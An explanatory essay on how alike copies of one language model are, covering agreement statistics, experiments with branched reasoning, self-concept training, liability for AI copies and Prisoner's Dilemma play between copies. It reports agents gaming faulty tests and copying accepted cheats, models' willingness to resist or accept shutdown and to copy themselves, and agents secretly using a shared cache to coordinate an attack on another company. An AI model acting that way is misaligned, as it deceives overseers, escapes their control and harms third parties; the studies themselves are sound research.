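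### A fair comparison with twins

A twin correlation measures how alike co-twins are compared with other people, while agreement between copies is usually an absolute rate, without comparison to other models. Two copies may both name Paris as the capital of France, but so would almost every other model.

For a fair comparison, researchers can subtract the agreement that would exist anyway. They need a baseline, which is the match rate for two randomly chosen people or two randomly chosen models on the same questions:

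excess agreement = (match rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The result is 0 for a pair that agrees no more than random pairs do and 1 for a pair that always agrees. Twins whose leanings correlate at 0.5 match on 67% of evenly split questions, while strangers match on 50%. The twins' excess agreement is therefore about 0.33. Suppose that two copies match on 90% of some other questions and different models match on 85%. The copies' excess agreement is (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), which is also 0.33. By this measure, the copies are no more alike than the twins, even though they match much more often, because different models already match more often than strangers do.

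*DRIP-R* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguous shop policies, ran each model three times on 98 customer-service scenarios. GPT-4.1 reached the same decision all three times in 69.5% of scenarios, and GPT-5 in only 34.2%. Different OpenAI models all agreed in 21.1%. Using that as the baseline, a rough calculation gives excess agreement of 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for GPT-5. These figures probably understate how alike the copies were, because another model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time.

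On the Minnesota personality questionnaire, people were much more consistent with themselves than separated twins were with each other. Unlike twins, copies of a language model in the same context are as similar to each other as each is to itself, because putting a question to two copies is the same procedure as putting it to one model in two new conversations.

A low match rate between copies need not reflect any lasting difference between them. GPT-5's copies disagreed the way one undecided person might give different answers on different days.

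### Beliefs of the model and beliefs of the instance

Once copies begin to reason, they can develop lasting differences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's apparent belief comes from its weights and how much from a particular run. They define a "belief" as a single number, inferred from some of the model's answers, that predicts its other answers. They take no position on whether models believe things as people do.

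The researchers used three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they gave the model 16 separate prompts. In some it had to give a probability, and in others it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

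For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked the remaining answers correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Each prompt was self-contained, with an instruction to reason afresh, so the 16 answers in effect came from 16 copies. The copies evidently agreed a good deal about which patients were likely to be ill.

Smolin and Wilder then "branched" two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases of each kind of question and had each model reason about each case five separate times, without settling on a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model for each kind. In a game of Werewolf, one branch might focus on a player's evasive answer while another focuses on how the player voted.

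The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers to one case that comes from differences between branches:

intraclass correlation = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

If the branches' average answers and the answers within each branch both had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the result would be 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. The measured values were typically around 0.5, so about half of the disagreement between copies looking at the same case depended on which reasoning they had started from, and the rest arose afterwards.

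An intraclass correlation of 0.5 between answers from the same branch means something different from a twin correlation of 0.5, because the comparison groups are very different. The twin correlation measures how alike co-twins are relative to the whole population. The branching correlation measures how alike answers from one branch are relative to other answers from the same model about the same case, which may already be close together. It could be 0.5 even if every answer fell between 60% and 64%.

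In a second experiment, the researchers produced 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and gave all 16 prompts after each one, so each piece of reasoning started a separate branch. They used a branch's probability estimates to predict decisions, and its decisions to predict probability estimates, both in that branch and in others. Evidence from a different branch usually predicted better than chance, but evidence from the same branch generally did better, sometimes by a lot. Asking one copy can therefore help predict what another will do, but asking the copy itself is generally better when possible.

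Both branched models are much less capable than today's best models. Stronger models might reach the same conclusion more reliably whichever way they start, or their longer reasoning might give them more chances to diverge.

### Cheating that spreads between copies

Smolin and Wilder's branches could not read each other's reasoning. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when copies can see each other's work. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions were not to write code that merely tricked the test, and to report any task they could not complete.

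The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. All the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so they had identical weights. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Those two figures alone don't prove influence, because agents may cheat more on some problems than on others. But in another experiment, Vaid changed only the record of teammates' work. Adding one cheat marked as accepted to that record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%.

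At these rates, copies with identical weights can disagree most of the time if their contexts differ. If copies decide independently, two that have seen no accepted cheat will make the same choice 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²), and two that have each seen one will do so 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). But a copy that has seen an accepted cheat and one that has not will make the same choice only 20% of the time (0.86 × 0.09 + 0.14 × 0.91), less than the 50% expected from two coin tosses. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats all the problems as equally likely to prompt cheating.

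Copies given different instructions also behaved differently. A copy of gpt-5.6-luna acting as a reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other copies then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 copies still cheated.

The tendency to cheat also stayed mostly within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

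The model's weights still affected how an agent behaved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also found that honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% where they stayed silent.

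An agent that cheats after its neighbour does is like a twin who follows the other into a job. The second agent had to see the cheating before it joined in, and more than half of the agents with a cheating neighbour did not join in.

### Identical weights, context and random seed

An operator can remove even the random differences between copies. A program's random choices normally come from a sequence of numbers fixed by a starting value called the seed. Two processes with the same weights, context and seed will write identical text, although in practice small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can break the match. When the texts are identical, the match rate is 100%, and so is the excess agreement wherever it can be calculated.

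If the operator stops the first process halfway through, the second still finishes its answer. If the operator inserts a word into the first one's context, only the first one's text can change. If both processes can place orders and the text includes an order for a water pump, two pumps will arrive. Like the separated Jims, the processes match only because of common causes, and neither depends on the other.

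A defender of the single-agent view could reply that this is one agent running twice, just as two printed copies of a novel are one novel. While the processes match perfectly, there is little point in arguing over the word "agent". But the view has the same awkward result here as it did for clones, because one agent would become two as soon as one process received a different word. Even while the processes matched, stopping "the agent" would mean stopping both of them.

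### Whether a model counts a copy as itself

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what models say about a duplicate. They further trained five models with publicly available weights on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Different versions learned that they were their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or intentions.

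The researchers then described another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was the model itself. In a separate scenario, they proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to a substitute. The table gives averages for the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
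|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The first column is not very surprising, since a model that has learned "anything with these weights is you" has nearly been given the answer. The other two columns are more informative because the dialogues did not cover what the model should accept. Most versions became willing to be replaced by an identical deployment and much less willing to be replaced by an unrelated one. The exception was the version that identified with its running process, which would end with either replacement. The versions that could have more than one self also approved making an unneeded copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of responses, compared with 15% without the extra training.

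The models chose between options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so real behaviour might differ. The results resemble the case of Nora, the emulated engineer whose beliefs about survival affected whether she could accept deletion.

But a model's answer can't establish how many agents there are. A small amount of training raised the share of "yes" answers from under 1% to 83% without connecting the two deployments.

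### Liability for what copies do

Courts will need a way to assign responsibility when one of many copies causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides this into two problems. "Thin" identity links each AI's action to a human who may be liable for it. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the AI that misbehaved.

Arbel and colleagues explain the second problem with imaginary identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty keeps the proceeds. They conclude that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second,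 where it has to punish both.

Punishing both twins might well work in the second case even if they are not one agent, because they share a goal and a penalty on both threatens it. Each twin still decides for herself whether to commit a crime or confess to one. Courts have sometimes held both twins responsible because they could not tell which one was. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not identify which identical twin was the father and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

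The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secure digital key and issue limited permissions to other AIs. For example, the manager might let one copy inspect a customer's network settings and another spend up to $100. Every action would carry the company's digital signature, so a victim could sue the company and trace its owner without finding out which copy had acted, or whether that copy still existed.

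The owners would normally lose no more than their stake in the company, but courts could hold them personally liable, for example if they had used the company to hide a fraud or given it too little money to cover its likely debts.

A-corps are also meant to solve the problem of thick identity. AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a manager would have good reason to give control only to AIs that shared its goals. A company that chose badly would waste its resources and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and to avoid causing harm because damages would cost them resources.

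The first part of the proposal is more convincing, because companies are already responsible for the acts of employees nobody can identify. The second part is a prediction about companies that do not exist, and it depends on AIs having lasting goals that money can help them achieve.

The scheme also has trouble with twins like the second Anna and Betty. Arbel and colleagues say it would work whether or not AIs care about their copies, as long as those copies belong to the same A-corp. But copies of one model might run two A-corps and care only that one of the companies succeeds. The first could break the law to help the second, then go bankrupt when its victims sued. A court would have to trace the money to detect the arrangement, because the weights would be the same if the two companies were honest rivals.

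## Model copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma: matching choices and separate interests

Two copies of one model could run rival companies, each with the goal of making its own company win. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple version of that conflict. In Ana and Eva's game, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ana therefore scores more by defecting, whatever her partner does. But if her partner is an exact copy of her, they will almost certainly both cooperate or both defect. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives her a reason to cooperate.

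### Lewis's two prisoners

The argument grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than the opaque box alone holds, yet players who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million.

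Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million if the other leaves the thousand. If both leave it, each gets a million, and if both take it, each gets only $1,000. His argument has five steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, the timing of the prediction doesn't matter, as long as the player's choice cannot affect it.
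2. One way to predict a choice is to make a replica of the player, put it in the same situation and see what it does.
3. Nobody has to make an actual prediction. The problem is the same if the million simply depends on what the replica does.
4. Another person in the same situation is also a replica, though perhaps a poor one.
5. Each prisoner's million depends on the other prisoner's choice, so each of them faces a Newcomb problem.

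Even a very poor replica can make leaving the thousand worth more on average than taking it. If p is the chance that the two choose alike, leaving it is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Leaving it is worth more once p exceeds 0.5005.

Lewis would have taken the $1,000 no matter how alike the prisoners were. His choice could not change his partner's, so he would end up $1,000 richer by taking it.

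### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the other side. In a 1983 column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each friend had to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. Hofstadter would then match each answer against the other nineteen for real money, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19.

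Hofstadter reasoned that a valid argument must convince every rational person. If reason alone settles the question, all rational players will give the same answer, so each should ask which choice would be better if everyone made it, and therefore cooperate. He called people superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do the same.

To show that this involves no telepathy, Hofstadter compared the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39, she changes her mind about what the boy's paper is likely to show, but she doesn't affect what he has written.

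Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. At least one of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh used his own inclinations to predict what the others would do. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed that about a third of the group would cooperate, and calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. He defected to take advantage of the cooperators he had predicted, and his forecast was close to the actual figure of 30%.

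Hofstadter's argument has a gap. If all rational players must agree, they could all agree that defecting pays more whatever the others do, and get $19 each. To get the $57 for cooperating together, a player also has to treat her own choice as a guide to whether everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.

### The evidential and causal answers

Evidential decision theory accepts that step. It rates an act by how well things can be expected to go, given that the player performs it. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two "psychological twins", who think alike and know it. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate.

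On the causal view, let q be the chance that the partner cooperates. It stays the same whatever Ana does:

- cooperating is worth 3q
- defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q, so it wins for every value of q, even against an exact copy.

On the evidential view, let p be the chance that the partner makes the same choice as Ana:

- cooperating is worth 3p
- defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

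Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 67% (twins correlated at 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 71% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 99% (near-perfect copy) | 2.97 | 1.04 |

Twins whose leanings correlate at 0.5 fall just short of the correlation they would need on an evenly split choice, which is about 0.62. Identical twins reach that level on some political attitudes but not in the trust games economists have given them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that real twins, who cooperate more than strangers, don't seem to do so through this kind of reasoning.

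The comparison assumes that Ana plays once, cares only about her own points, and doesn't yet know which way she leans. If she knew, she could predict her copy's choice from that leaning, and she would learn nothing more about it from her final choice.

The calculation also assumes that a match is equally likely whether Ana cooperates or defects, and this can give the wrong answer. Suppose 95% of people cooperate. Two strangers then match about 90% of the time, far above the threshold. But a stranger is 95% likely to cooperate whatever Ana does, so she can expect 2.85 points from cooperating and 4.80 from defecting. The full evidential formula therefore separates the chance that her partner cooperates if she does (a) from the chance that her partner cooperates if she defects (b). She should cooperate when 3a > 1 + 4b. A high match rate therefore favors cooperation only if a is much larger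 than b.

Evidential theorists can point out that players who cooperate with a copy score 3 points, while those who defect score 1. Causal theorists answer that such situations reward irrational choices. They can still accept that it would be wise, before the game begins, to become the kind of person who cooperates. For language models, this could happen in training. A developer who trains one model and runs two copies of it influences both players. If the developer wants both to score well, even a causal theorist would advise training the model to cooperate with its copies.

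### Models told how similar their partner is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone defector got 3 points and a lone cooperator 0, while mutual cooperation gave 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a percentage for how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, meaning how alike the two were in reasoning about the same strategic problem. They also told it that the partner had the same information and was independently maximising its own points.

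When the instructions did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The researchers then tried similarity levels from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps, collecting ten answers from each model at each level.

| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Sharp switch from defection to cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Gradual move from defection to cooperation |
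| Qwen 3.5 27B | Move from defection to cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two choices at every level |

The six models in the first three rows always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

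GPT 5.4 mini's written reasoning at 100% similarity was that defecting is better whatever the partner does, and that the partner would reason the same way and defect too. Two copies of this model would match every time and get 1 point each, instead of the 2 they would each get by cooperating. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much the same argument in an answer at 100%, although at 80% it had sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth more.

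Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Concern for its own payoff was prominent in every model's reasoning at every level of similarity. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent.

That is less surprising given that the instructions told the models to maximise their own points. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what produced an answer. But the models' choices support the same conclusion. The players' combined score is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always adds a point to the total. A player who cared equally about both scores would cooperate without knowing anything about similarity, but eight of the nine models defected.

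Gemini and Claude cooperated at high similarity scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Someone might therefore use a false score to get such a model to cooperate with a partner that intends to defect.

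In a more realistic test, the researchers calculated scores from the models' answers to existing sets of questions and let different models play each other. When the scores came from questions about morality or personality, the average payoff was about 1.7 points, compared with 2 for full cooperation. When they came from a very difficult exam, on which the models' answers differed a lot, the average was 1.02. Only the scores changed between the two cases, not the models' dispositions. GPT 5.4 mini defected even when the score was high.

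Most of the models in these experiments were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may behave differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

### A similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues also proposed a formula for what many of the models seemed to be doing. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In their "similarity equilibrium", a player who considers changing assumes that each partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise carry on as before. With their payoffs:

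- If both players are defecting, one who switches to cooperation expects 2b points, compared with 1 for staying. Switching pays if b is above 1/2.
- If both are cooperating, one who switches to defection expects b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b points, compared with 2 for staying. Switching doesn't pay if b is at least 1/2.

Above 50%, mutual cooperation is therefore stable and mutual defection is not. If b is 0, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players always make the same choice, so the best option is the one with the better outcome when both choose it, as Hofstadter argued.

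The 50% and 5/7 thresholds apply to different probabilities. In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that the two choices matched for any reason. Here b is the chance that the partner follows a change, and a partner who doesn't follow may still happen to match. The models used both interpretations. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 80% similarity as an 80% chance of a match, and under that interpretation these payoffs make cooperation worthwhile above 75%. Qwen 3.5 27B treated 40% similarity as a 40% chance that the partner would copy its choice and a 60% chance that the partner would defect anyway, which puts the threshold at 50%. At a stated similarity of 60%, cooperation is therefore worthwhile under the second interpretation but not the first.

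The formula predicted some of the changes in behaviour well. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 points and then to 10, the predicted threshold fell to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%.

The 50% threshold predicted the models' choices less well with three players. Each player could put 1 point into a fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. If its partners would not otherwise contribute, a player who contributes at similarity b gets back 0.5 from its own point and an average of 0.5b from each partner, for a total of 0.5 + b. Keeping the point is worth 1, so the threshold is again 50%. But only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing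 altogether.

Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of two partners is 50% likely to follow, the chance that both do is only 25%. That may have made the models less likely to contribute, although a contributor can break even on average without both partners following. It becomes less likely that everyone follows as the group grows. If each of ten partners is 90% likely to follow, the chance that all of them do is about 35%.

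Kundu and colleagues offer the formula as a description of behaviour and don't claim it shows what a rational player should do. A causal decision theorist would reject its central assumption, because one player's change of mind doesn't cause the other player to change too. Some games also have no similarity equilibrium when b is between 0 and 1.

### The same name or the same reasoning

A model might cooperate with a copy because they share a name, rather than because the copy is likely to make the same choice. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of the name. Two models played 20 rounds of a two-player version of the common-fund game that the Japanese twins played. Each model received 10 points a round and got back 0.8 of every point it put in. Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing "another AI agent" in some games and a player with its own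 name in others. The second description was false in these experiments. GPT-4o, for example, was playing Claude Sonnet 4.

Naming the partner changed how much the models contributed, but in no consistent direction. When both models had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When GPT-4o was instructed to be selfish and Sonnet 4 was given only the rules, each contributed about 2 points more if told it was playing itself. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasons. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and those two increases became small decreases. These models evidently had no stable tendency to favour a partner because they were told it was the same model.

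A much larger experiment in 2026 separated the effect of calling the partner a copy from the effect of expecting it to choose the same way. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models' apparent favouritism towards copies came from expecting the partner to follow the same policy. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Common origin therefore mattered only as evidence of how the partner would choose.

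### A shared memory that nobody mentioned

Copies can also depend on each other without predicting anything. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents running the same model a place to store notes. The instructions described this place as part of each agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents. Two of the agents each had half of a problem that neither could solve alone.

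In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by a number it did not have. The second agent had 659838, whose digits add up to 39, and needed the first agent's sum. Each agent saved its own sum under the label used in the task, checked the notes again, found the other sum and submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326. The notes did not show who had written them, so an agent could use its partner's work without knowing that it had a partner.

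Both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with shared notes, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had private notes instead, no pair succeeded in either version. Because their weights were identical, the agents approached the problem the same way, but this did not give one agent access to a number that only the other had.

The result also depended on the instructions' advice to "check your workspace again before submitting". With that advice, agents running OpenAI's gpt-6-astra read each other's notes in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one, because they usually looked only at the start, before their partners had written anything.

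This was not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither agent could gain at the other's expense. It was closer to two people unknowingly sharing a notebook. The agents also didn't accept everything they found. In the same run, a third agent, working on a separate problem, found the fourth agent's answer of 77 under the label that the third agent had used for its own answer. The third agent judged 77 to be wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

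Abrahamsson and colleagues also describe a case of agents communicating outside such experiments. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments turned a shared software cache into a message board. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 took part in an attack on the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, while the rest used the board without joining the attack.

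Copies may still have an advantage when they need to coordinate. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves and poorly with other models. Identical twins had a similar advantage when they tried to match answers without talking, and similar habits could explain both results.

### One decision in two places

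Kundu and colleagues point out that two AI agents may use the same program to make their decisions. If the program's output determines what both agents do, there can seem to be only one decision, carried out in two places. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory treats such choices as logically linked rather than merely correlated. On this view, it makes no sense for Ana to wonder what her copy would do if she alone chose differently, because the same reasoning produces both her choice and her copy's.

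This is a good argument for taking the copy's likely choice into account, but a weaker one for calling the two a single agent. The rules of arithmetic also guaranteed that Hofstadter's schoolchildren would get the same answer, but they were still two children taking the same test. Changing one copy's finished answer wouldn't change the other's, as with any two matching processes.

In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a rich institute invites twenty people to claim a billion dollars by telegram. It will pay only if exactly one person replies, and the winner may not share the money. If all twenty reason identically and reach a definite answer, either everyone replies or nobody does, and no one wins. Their best strategy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if a particular number comes up. Exactly one person will then reply about 38% of the time. A single agent who controlled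 all twenty replies would send one telegram and collect the money every time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models behaved more like two agents predicting each other than like one agent acting twice. They cooperated when they expected a match, defected when they did not, and treated a similar stranger as well as they treated a copy. A model could also be wrong about its partner, for example if it trusted a high similarity score and cooperated with GPT 5.4 mini. An evidential player goes further than Scott Buresh did by counting her own choice as evidence, but she still uses that evidence to predict what someone else will do.

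The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that two prisoners in the dilemma can act together because each knows that the other is rational and how the other ranks the outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor has no interest in the result. Two copies that acted together might form a plural agent. The cooperation between Kundu and colleagues' models is poor evidence that they formed one, because they were instructed to pursue their own points separately and rarely mentioned their combined payoff.
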